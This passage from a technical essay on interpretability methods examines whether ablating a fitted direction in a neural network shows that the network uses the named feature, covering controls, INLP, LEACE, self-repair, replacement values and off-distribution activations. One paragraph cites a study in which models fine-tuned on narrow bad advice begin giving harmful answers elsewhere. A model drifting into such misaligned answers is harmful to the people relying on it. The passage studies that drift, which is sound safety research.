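| Direction with equal variance, from content the reader ignores | 0% |
| Random mixture of eight principal components, one of which is t's direction | 12.5% on average |

Ablating the failure direction does far more damage than ablating either of the first two controls, although the network does not use f. Ablating an output-matched control could also cause no measured damage, since a direction can disturb text on other subjects without affecting t. Matching autoencoder components for activity has the same limitation, because two components can fire equally often and strongly even when only one carries t.

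Only mixtures of the top eight principal components come close to matching the failure direction's effect. About 9% of them would remove more than 36% of the reading, because they happen to point near t. If t were not among those eight components, ablating the mixtures would do no damage either. A control is a demanding comparison for the failure direction only if the control itself contains task content.

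In case B, where the network uses f, the failure direction could pass all the same tests. Passing them is good evidence that the network is sensitive to something along the direction, but it is not evidence for causal use over a shared subspace.

### The missing control

Telling the two cases apart requires a control direction that overlaps with the task content as much as the fitted direction does but is unrelated to the named feature. Nadaf (2026) identifies a closely related gap in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of how models trained on narrow bad advice start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In each of three layers, Nadaf found a subspace of at most four dimensions that distinguished reckless from cautious speakers. Removing these subspaces throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing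 random subspaces of the same size left it at 27.5%.

Nadaf points out that the random subspace held a much smaller share of the activations. The comparison therefore can't show whether the effect is specific to this direction or would occur with any direction the model measurably uses. A control matched for use would have separated these explanations, but Nadaf did not run one.

We can build such a control in the linear examples by adding a third dimension that the reader ignores, which records the language of the question. In case A, the failure direction is then (0.6, 0.8, 0). The control direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the same overlap with t but none with the part of the failure direction at right angles to t. On the question with t = 1 and f = 0, deleting either direction lowers the reading from 1 to 0.64, so overlap with t accounts for all of the damage.

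In case B, the failure direction is (0, 1, 0), which has no overlap with t, so a matched control is (0, 0, 1). On the question with t = 1 and f = 1, deleting the failure direction lowers the reading from 1 to 0.64. Deleting the control doesn't change the reading, so the extra damage must come from f.

To choose controls in a real model, the researcher must already know which content the task needs, which is the point in dispute. Choosing them by how much they harm the task would be circular, since the harm would match that of the fitted direction by construction. Each control should also remove about as much from each activation as the fitted direction does, and matching the average overlap does not guarantee this.

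In ordinary data, it may be impossible to keep the control unrelated to a failure feature. If correct answers have t = 2 and failed answers have t = 1, their components along the control direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) differ by 0.6 even when they are in the same language. A probe could use that difference to detect failures. Avoiding this would again require failed and correct answers with equal evidence.

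As a partial control for the overthinking direction, a researcher could fit directions from correct answers to wrong answers that were not labelled overthinking, and delete those. These directions overlap heavily with the overthinking direction, so they would probably share much of the same task content. If deleting them reduced accuracy as much, the damage could be explained without anything specific to overthinking. But these directions might also encode a general signal that the answer is going wrong, so equal damage would not rule out that the model uses such a signal.

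## Does ablation remove the information the direction was named for?

A comparison with random directions assumes that deleting a direction removes the feature it is named for. Jiang checked this by deleting the direction found by one probe, then training a second probe on the edited activations. If the deletion had removed the information, the second probe should have done worse than the first.

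Ablation hardly ever removed the information. Jiang trained 60 small networks on three tasks: parity (whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd), bracket depth, and tracking the order of three objects through a series of swaps and rotations. In 58 of the networks, the second probe scored within 0.02 of the first. In the transformers trained on brackets, both probes were perfectly accurate. Bracket depth has eleven possible values, so its probe uses several directions, but deleting all of them did not remove the information.

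Jiang explains the result with an activation that holds the same value twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the first probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), so the first probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The effect on the task depends on which coordinate the network reads. If it reads the first, it gets zero and fails the task, although y is still in the activation. Task performance stays the same if it reads the second, even though the network uses y.

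We can't tell from either result whether the network could do the task without y, because y was still available in both cases. The large drop shows that the network reads something along the deleted direction. The near-zero drop shows even less, because the edit left intact the copy of y that the network reads. The same objection applies to Rodrigues and Kang's puzzle-solving network, where deleting the probe directions did no more harm than deleting random ones. Without a second probe, we don't know whether those deletions removed the information about broken rules.

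A near-zero drop in performance can also mean that the activations varied little along the deleted direction. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M on parity, using a language model that keeps a running state instead of looking back over earlier tokens. The probe direction carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it changed the activations very little and reduced the model's advantage over guessing by only 0.02%.

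The result also depends on which layer is tested. When Jiang fine-tuned the same model on brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but deleting its direction there removed only 0.7% of the advantage over guessing. Four layers earlier, the deletion removed 46%. A researcher who tested only the layer with the best probe would have concluded that the model did not use bracket depth.

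### Deleting directions until no probe works

If one deletion leaves the information in place, a researcher can delete more directions, usually by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method Kumar and colleagues tested. Each round trains a new linear probe on the edited activations and deletes the probe's direction, or all of its directions if the property has several values. The rounds end when a new probe does no better than guessing.

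The deleted directions span a subspace. The researcher then deletes this subspace while the network runs and compares the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. In the (y, y) example, the first round removes one copy of y and the second round removes the other.

In Jiang's experiments on parity and the three-object task, deleting one direction reduced the small networks' advantage over guessing by at most 4.9%. Deleting the INLP subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network design and task, while deleting random subspaces reduced it by at most 3.9%.

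Jiang found a similar contrast on parity in two larger fine-tuned language models. Pythia-160M lost 71% of its advantage over guessing and Mamba-130M lost 89%. Ablating random subspaces of the same size reduced that advantage by 2.4% and 1.3%, respectively. For a model with 98% accuracy on a yes-or-no task, a 71% loss would mean falling to about 64% accuracy.

These averages are imprecise, since each comes from four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The erasure was also incomplete. Jiang stopped after removing 256 directions, when the new probe had fallen to chance in only four of the 16 runs across both models and two tasks. On parity, new probes still averaged 54% accuracy in Pythia and 64% in Mamba, where guessing gives 50%. Jiang therefore treats the measured damage as a lower bound on the damage from complete erasure. That is reasonable if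 the damage comes from losing parity, but some of it may come from losing other content in the deleted subspace.

The bracket results are weaker. Ablation removed 0.92 of Pythia's advantage, but ablating a random subspace of the same size removed 0.42, because 256 directions are a third of its 768-dimensional activation. In Mamba, ablation removed 0.71 and the random control removed 0.10. In the small transformers, deleting 32 directions removed 0.83, compared with 0.04 for the random control. But deleting those 32 directions did not erase bracket depth, since a new probe could still detect it after 100 directions were deleted.

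One small Mamba network gave the opposite result. Using INLP to remove only 23 directions from its last layer reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4% but did not hurt the network's performance. No later layer existed to recompute parity. The output weights may have used it in a form that the probe could not detect.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

Jiang's test follows the amnesic probing experiments of Elazar and colleagues, who used INLP to erase grammatical properties from BERT and added two controls.

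The first control, random deletion, mattered most for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, because erasing them took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but random deletion alone lowered it to 12.3%. The evidence that BERT uses the information was stronger for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Erasing them took 264 dimensions and left accuracy at 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after random deletion.

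In the second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the property by attaching the correct label to each edited activation as 32 extra numbers, then retrained the part of the model that turns activations into words. If the damage came from losing the property, the label should repair it. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had evidently removed other information too.

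Retraining can also make up for unrelated losses, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, so full recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Retraining the edited model without the labels would have shown how much the labels contributed to the recovery.

In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid each word and had BERT predict it from context. Deleting the part-of-speech directions lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy on conjunctions only to 72.9%. After the part-of-speech directions were deleted, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if it no longer had information about which kind of word belonged in the gap.

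### Erasing the same property with a smaller edit

INLP often deletes far more than it needs to. Kumar and colleagues showed that its probes can also pick up features of the main task, and every extra round risks deleting more of them. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of the same name, proves that linear erasure requires much less. Suppose examples are grouped by their value of the property. If every group has the same average activation, no linear probe for the property can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. This holds for the convex losses normally used to train such probes, including that of logistic regression. The converse also holds, so a property is hidden from linear probes exactly when the group averages are equal.

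For a property with two values, deleting the difference-in-means direction is enough. In the (y, y) example, that direction is (0.71, 0.71), and deleting it leaves (0, 0). Jiang's second probes succeeded because the deleted directions came from probe weights, which need not point along the mean difference. Parity also has only two values, so deleting one direction would have been enough, but INLP deleted between 66 and 100 of the 128 directions on average. Jiang did not test whether deleting just one would have done as much harm.

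Mean projection extends the idea to properties with more values by deleting one mean-difference direction for each value. LEACE goes further and finds the smallest average change that makes the group averages equal. It takes into account how the activations vary:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening).
2. Remove the directions along which the group averages now differ.
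3. Undo the rescaling.

For two groups, the result is

h' = h − δ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the overall average activation, δ is the difference between the group averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix. LEACE measures the property with w, which acts like a probe's weights, and subtracts it along δ, whereas ordinary ablation uses one direction for both.

The brain recording (s + n, n), with signal s and heartbeat n, shows why this helps. Neither deleting the probe's weights nor deleting the pattern removed only the signal. LEACE measures s with the weights (1, −1) and subtracts it along the pattern (1, 0). If both sources average zero, the result is (n, n), with the signal completely removed and the heartbeat unchanged.

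*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. Without any deletion, BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after each deletion, with its accuracy after deleting an equal number of random directions in brackets.

| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
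|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.74% (4.67%) | 79.49% (93.98%) | 86.82% (93.71%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.60% (4.86%) | 65.39% (93.85%) | 70.96% (94.01%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95% (90.21%) | 86.87% (94.05%) | 90.18% (93.95%) |

After ablation with any of the three methods, new probes were only about as accurate as always guessing the most common label. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by about 85 points with INLP but only 7 with LEACE, so most of INLP's damage probably came from removing other information. For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than random deletion, so by the standard of Elazar and colleagues it gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. Mean projection and LEACE did more harm than their random controls in every case.

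The revision supports the original conclusion that these properties matter for word prediction, but they appear much less important. The choice of method can also change where a property seems to matter. When *LEACE* applied INLP and its own method to coarse parts of speech in BERT, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP had removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE had removed 17.

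Some information about a property can remain even when two groups have equal averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples from the two groups better than chance. Suppose one group has scores of −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 0, 0 and 0. Both average 0, but a random member of the second group outscores a random member of the first two times out of three.

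Averages estimated from a sample may also be slightly wrong for new data. This could partly explain why Liu's classifier still distinguished three kinds of medical error on new answers after all three mean-difference directions were deleted. Researchers should therefore run the refit check on fresh data even when the erasure should in theory be complete.

### How later layers compensate

Even a complete erasure at one layer can have little effect if later layers compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on a different prompt.

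One study measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the predicted word, and how far that score fell when the layer was ablated. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the predicted word, and some later layers that normally lowered the word's score lowered it less.

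Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word, and for some words it exceeded the head's direct contribution.

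Possibly 30% of this repair came from the step that rescales each activation to a standard length, which enlarges whatever remains after an ablation. Rescaling can also have a large effect in directional ablation. In case A, where the evidence t and the failure feature f overlap, deleting the failure direction turned (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which has a length of 0.8. Rescaling that to length one gives (0.8, −0.6), so the reading from the reader (1, 0) falls by 20% instead of 36%.

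Some compensation may be part of how transformers normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they removed a layer's contribution, the next layer often added a vector pointing partly in the same direction as the missing one. They caution that this removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that the response may be separate from the normal corrections.

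Patrawala and colleagues also estimated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. Along some directions, the layer's output changed by an almost equal and opposite amount, so a small edit would mostly vanish from the residual stream one layer later. Deleting a feature along such a direction might do little harm even if the network used that feature.

McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda removed the outputs of whole components, so we cannot infer from their results how much a network repairs after losing one direction. Amnesic probing gives more direct evidence. When Elazar and colleagues used it to erase coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers had evidently rebuilt most of the information, perhaps from traces that linear probes could not detect. A refit check at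 the edited layer would not have detected this, so researchers need to train new probes at later layers too.

Researchers can also erase the property at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The procedure erases the property at the first layer, then runs the edited activations through to the next layer before calculating the erasure there. Each erasure therefore accounts for whatever the network has rebuilt so far.

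Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B in this way raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. A cruder method, which also equalizes the group averages but ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. The results suggest that these models rely on part-of-speech information, but they also show that the choice of eraser can greatly inflate the estimate of how much.

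### Disabling a detector and disabling the task

Preventing a probe from detecting information is different from removing that information from the network's computation, and some studies measure only the first. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then erased the signal in five models with RLACE, a method that looks for the projection that most weakens linear probes. The share of correct–incorrect pairs that the probes ranked properly fell to about chance in all five models. In Qwen2-7B, it fell from 91% to 51%.

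Cho and colleagues say that the subspace is "necessary for detection", and the result supports this. In their conclusion, however, they call the direction "causal and necessary". The erasure experiment does not support a claim that the models need the direction to answer questions, because it used activations recorded while the models read answers supplied by the researchers, and did not measure the models' own answers. A network could accurately represent whether an answer is correct without using that information later, in which case erasing it would ruin the detector without changing any of the network's answers.

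Another of their tests has the same limitation. They looked for a small subspace where swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect answer would reverse a classifier's output, and found that at most five dimensions were enough. They ran this test on stored activations, so it shows how many dimensions the classifier needs but not how many the language model uses. Their steering experiments did run the models, and pushing Qwen2-7B along its probe direction changed its error rate by up to 9.1 points. This is evidence, independent of the erasure, that the model's answers are sensitive to the direction.

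Cho and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the erasure method. After 32 rounds of INLP, detectors still ranked 58% to 75% of pairs correctly, so the signal would have seemed much harder to remove if INLP had been the only method used.

Ablation can also ruin the task without removing the information. In the (y, y) example with the reader (1, 0), deleting the first coordinate ruins the task, but a newly trained probe can still recover y perfectly from the second. Researchers therefore have to test both the task and a newly trained probe after the same edit. Radwan's sentiment experiment did neither, because it tested the edited activations with a classifier trained before the edit.

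### What complete erasure can still remove by accident

Suppose an edit passes the refit check, no later layer rebuilds the property, and the network fails the task. Jiang concludes from such a result that the network cannot solve the task without the deleted directions, but warns that the computation may happen elsewhere. The result also doesn't show which of the deleted information the task needed.

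In case A, deleting the failure direction removes f completely. If f is unrelated to t, a new linear probe for f will fail, so the deletion passes the refit check. It still spoils the answers because it also removes 36% of the reading of t.

LEACE would avoid this mistake. If f is present on half of the questions and unrelated to t, LEACE replaces f with its average of 0.5. The reading becomes t + 0.3, which is 1.3 when t = 1 and 0.3 when t = 0. Both are on the correct side of the 0.8 threshold, so no answers change. In case B, where the network does use f, the same edit would change answers. LEACE can therefore distinguish the two cases when the researcher has labels for f itself and f is unrelated to t.

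A failure label rarely meets those conditions. If failed answers have less evidence t on average than correct ones, a linear probe can predict failure from t alone. Any edit that stops linear probes from predicting failure must therefore make the average of t equal in the two groups. LEACE would lower t in a typical correct answer, which could make that answer wrong even if the network had never used f.

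## Could the damage come from activations the network never produces?

Ablating a direction can also cause damage by creating an activation unlike those the network normally produces. During training, the later layers learn only from activations that the earlier layers produce, so they may malfunction when given one outside that range, regardless of what the deleted direction represented.

Suppose a network's reading normally equals the evidence t. Its activations also have a component p along a direction d, and p lies between 4 and 6 on every input and carries no information about t. A later unit outputs max(0, 2 − p), and the network subtracts this output from the reading. The unit outputs 0 on every natural input, so differences in p never affect the reading. Deleting d sets p to 0, so the unit outputs 2 and the reading falls from t to t − 2, even though the network did not use p. Setting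 p to 5 on every input would have left the reading at t.

### Choosing a replacement value

Ordinary ablation sets the component along d to zero, but a researcher can set it to any value c:

h' = h − d(d·h) + c·d

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. The common alternatives to setting activations to zero each test something slightly different.

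| Replacement | What the network receives along d | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, not even the part common to all inputs | How well does the network do with the whole component missing? |
| Dataset mean | A fixed average value | How much does performance depend on differences between inputs along d? |
| Value from another input | A natural value, but often the wrong one | How well does the network do when d carries misleading information? |
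| Optimised constant | The fixed value that does the least harm | How well can the network do with no information about the input along d? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, accordingly treats a large drop after zero replacement only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal".

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify small photographs, then fixed more and more of their feature maps (the outputs of learned image filters) at either zero or the mean. Fixing them at zero did significantly less damage. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero was a value they normally produced. The mean may not be. For example, a unit that outputs 0 on nine images and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1, which it never produces. This may explain why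 zero did less damage, but activations along directions in a transformer's residual stream don't tend to be zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one or conflict with the rest of the activation.

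Spoofing is damage caused by the replacement value itself rather than by the loss of information. One way to reduce it is to use the constant that keeps the edited model's predictions closest to the original ones. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. This includes randomly drawn values, because their expected damage is an average over the constants they might equal, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Any extra damage from using zero, the mean or another input's value is therefore spoofing.

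Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". They ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately). For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a value from another input. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value. The percentages could be quite different for a single direction, and even the best constant may cause some damage of its own.

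An optimised constant would make every answer right again in case A, where deleting the failure direction turned every yes into a no. With c = 0.5, the reading is 0.94 when t = 1 and 0.30 when t = 0, and both are on the correct side of the 0.8 threshold. In case B, no constant can preserve all the answers, because they depend on f as well as t.

This contrast depends on the threshold tolerating some error in the reading. In case A, the edit still narrows the gap between the readings for t = 1 and t = 0 from 1 to 0.64, whatever the constant. Performance would therefore still drop on a task that needed finer distinctions in t, even though the network does not use f. Liu set the overthinking component to zero, so repeating the test with an optimised constant would show how much of the 3.6-point drop depends on the choice of zero.

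The choice between replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with their means sometimes matters little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school mathematics by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. The choice mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looked for backup heads that take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one identified the backups with a score of 0.603 using zeros and 0.753 using means, where 0.5 is chance.

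Even a mean replacement may do damage mainly by disturbing a sensitive part of the network. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of one block of an image classifier at a time with its mean. They then made a second edit of the same length in the same place, with its entries shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In MambaVision-T, the mean replacements lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled edits lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In two classifiers that use only attention, the mean replacement lowered accuracy more than the shuffled edit did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T.

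The near-equality in MambaVision is partly due to the small total damage. Relative to that total, content mattered about as much to accuracy as it did in Swin-T. Removing all the blocks of one type also did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as removing them one at a time did in total, far more than shuffled edits could account for. The blocks therefore carried useful content that the single ablations mostly failed to detect.

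### When leaving the natural range matters

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures how far common edits move activations from those a network produces naturally. Its main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that points in one group must move to match the other. The paper compares the distance between edited and natural activations with a baseline distance between groups of natural activations.

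Grant and colleagues tested three kinds of edit on Llama models: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximations, and swapping the contents of a learned subspace between inputs. All three exceeded the baseline. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

None of these edits is directional ablation, which moves activations differently. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Deleting the first coordinate turns (x, y) into (0, y), which is always inside. But if the disc is centred on (5, 0), the same deletion puts every activation at least 4 units outside it. Replacing the first coordinate with its mean of 5 would keep them all inside.

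Replacing the value along a direction with its mean can also create activations the network never produces if its activations lie along a curve. If they lie on a circle, for example, this moves most of them into the empty middle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a language model's activations followed a curve as the mean of the distribution it was predicting changed. Steering in a straight line produced predictions that did not fit the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them closer to it.

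Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation under study. The simplest example is a change that the next weights multiply by zero. Another is a change that preserves a value's sign when later layers depend only on that sign. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim, since an edit can alter an intermediate layer without changing the final answer.

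A divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In the paper's example, each activation has four numbers and there are two classes. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The next layer has three ReLU units, and the network chooses class A if the sum of their outputs is positive. One of these units adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two. The result is never above zero for the four natural activations, so the unit is inactive on all of them.

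The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now chooses class A. The steering seems to have worked, but the whole score comes from the unit that is silent on natural inputs. (The other class B activation also switches to class A, but through a unit that class A normally uses.)

An ablation can cause this kind of damage even if it keeps activations between natural ones. For example, the average of the two class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a score of zero, so the network would not assign it to class A.

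Hidden pathways can also cause what Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes, which appear only in some contexts. They extend the example with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. After the edit, the network chooses class A when that number is below 0.75 and class C when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, the network could choose class C only if the number exceeded 1. An edit that seems safe on one set of questions may therefore cause errors on another.

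The proposed remedy applies to edits that a researcher trains, such as swaps between learned subspaces. It adds a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, when the edited activation is far from the average of natural activations with the intended combination of features. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced this divergence without making the swaps less accurate.

In an artificial ten-class task, Grant and colleagues trained the subspace using only a version of this penalty. The Earth Mover's Distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned subspace also worked better on groups of classes it had not been trained on. However, the method reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart.

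The remedy also requires natural examples of the intended combination, which are hard to find for a failure direction.

### A pathway that is normally dormant

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied hidden pathways in activation patching, which replaces part of an activation h with its value from another input. Patching along a direction v replaces only the component v·h. If the output changes as expected, researchers often conclude that the network stores the feature along v.

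Their small example is a network that copies a number x. Its activation is h = (x, 0, x), and its reader is r = (0, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 0 + x = x. The first coordinate varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second coordinate is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the first two coordinates and leaves out the third. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the third coordinate. The inputs differ in the ignored first coordinate, and patching along v turns that difference into a change in the dormant second coordinate.

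The same thing happens with ablation. Deleting v changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input. A researcher would see the task fail completely, although the third coordinate still holds x. By the readout formula, the output falls by (r·v)(v·h), where r·v comes entirely from the dormant coordinate and v·h comes entirely from the ignored one.

Changing the replacement value doesn't solve the problem, because setting the component along v to any constant makes the output the same for every x. But deleting the first two coordinates leaves (0, 0, x), and the network works perfectly. The larger deletion does less harm because it also removes the false value that the smaller one creates.

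Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like Li and Janson's. The model's choice of name depends partly on which name came first. Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributed little to this task. Makelov and colleagues searched the block's 3,072 hidden activations for a direction that, when patched, would make the model behave as if the order of the names were reversed. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would remove the preference, and anything larger would reverse it.

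| What they patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its part that the relevant later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name rather than weakening it. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. A search also found an effective direction after the block's weights were replaced with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the block had learned.

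### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly along directions that later weights map to zero, so a good feature direction may have a large component that those weights map to zero.

Wu and colleagues show this in the copying network, where Makelov and colleagues regard the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), as the correct direction. Its component along the reader is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only this component raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject the correct direction as well.

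That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we scale it back to length one, the patch has its full effect, but so does the corresponding part of the suspicious direction. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. Neither version of the test identifies the correct direction in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' objection.

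They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's choice of name only 4.2% of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage reduction in preference can be trivial if the preference was weak. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one choice, so a component still matters if patching it consistently removes almost half of the preference.

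The deeper disagreement is over what counts as the network's real mechanism. If we rotate the coordinates of the copying network, the suspicious direction looks like the ordinary carrier of x, and the other two coordinates cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but argue that heads and MLP blocks are natural units in a real model, so an account that requires cancellation inside an unimportant block is less plausible. In the toy network, both descriptions fit every natural input. An ablation result can't show which is right, because it depends on how the network responds to an unnatural input.

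### What carries over to ablation

Ablation is a patch that uses zero as the other input's value, so the same algebra applies. Makelov and colleagues also tested a subtraction of the same form, x − v(v·x), as a way to change facts stored in GPT-2 XL. In some layers it closely matched the effect of an established fact-editing method, and its effect almost vanished when they removed the part of v that the output weights ignore. But they let v have any length and designed it to reproduce the edit, so this result does not show that ordinary ablations often activate dormant pathways.

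Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction with a large effect on the output, which favours dormant pathways. Researchers usually choose ablation directions differently, for example by taking a difference in means, which contains only content that differs between the groups. In the copying network, this direction would be (0.71, 0, 0.71), with no dormant part, and deleting it would correctly show that the network needs x. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where most directional ablations take place, because earlier components cannot send information around it at the same token position.

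In another respect, ablation is more vulnerable than patching. A successful patch must produce a particular new answer, which a random malfunction would rarely do. In an ablation experiment, researchers usually look only for worse performance, which almost any malfunction can cause.

### Checks for off-distribution damage

A researcher can start by plotting the natural values of d·h and checking whether the replacement value falls among them. This would detect the problem in the example where p lies between 4 and 6. It would miss the problem in the copying network if x ranged from −5 to 5, because zero would then be an ordinary value of v·h and only its combination with the third coordinate would be unnatural. Comparing whole activations, for example by their distance from the nearest natural ones, can detect such combinations. But in thousands of dimensions, a large change in one component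 may barely affect the total distance.

Neither comparison shows that divergence caused the damage. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from image generators. At a typical editing strength, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the natural range, and the researchers attributed the damage to this. But a stronger edit also removes more content, so we would expect much the same result whether the damage came from the unnatural lengths or the lost content.

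A researcher can learn more by varying the strength of the deletion, subtracting α·d(d·h) and increasing α from 0 to 1. If performance falls while the activations are still within their natural range, an unnatural activation is a less likely cause. A sudden drop at high strength is ambiguous, because the two causes could produce almost the same curve. In case A, the reading for t = 1 falls below the threshold of 0.8 at α = 0.56 because the edit has removed too much of t. In the example with the silent unit, an input with p = 5 activates the unit at α = 0.6. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability under strong steering as the result of activations leaving their natural range, but it assumes this link, so the model's fit to a curve would not establish the cause.

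Replacing the component with values from other inputs keeps d·h in its natural range. If the damage disappears, deleting the component probably did harm because zero was an unusual value. If the damage remains, the network may depend on something along d, or the replacement value may conflict with the rest of the activation. Taking values from inputs that are otherwise similar makes conflicts less likely.

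Researchers can also record which later units become active only after the edit, a check that Grant and colleagues suggest for ReLU networks. They could then repeat the ablation while holding those units at their values from the unedited run, which would show how much of the damage passes through them. Any remaining damage could come from the named feature or from other content along the same direction.

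## Which experiments could tell use from shared subspace?

Deleting the failure direction can lower a reading by the same amount whether the network ignores the failure feature (case A) or uses it (case B). Repeating the deletion on more questions would measure the loss more precisely but would not show which case applies.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers who make a causal claim to specify three things:

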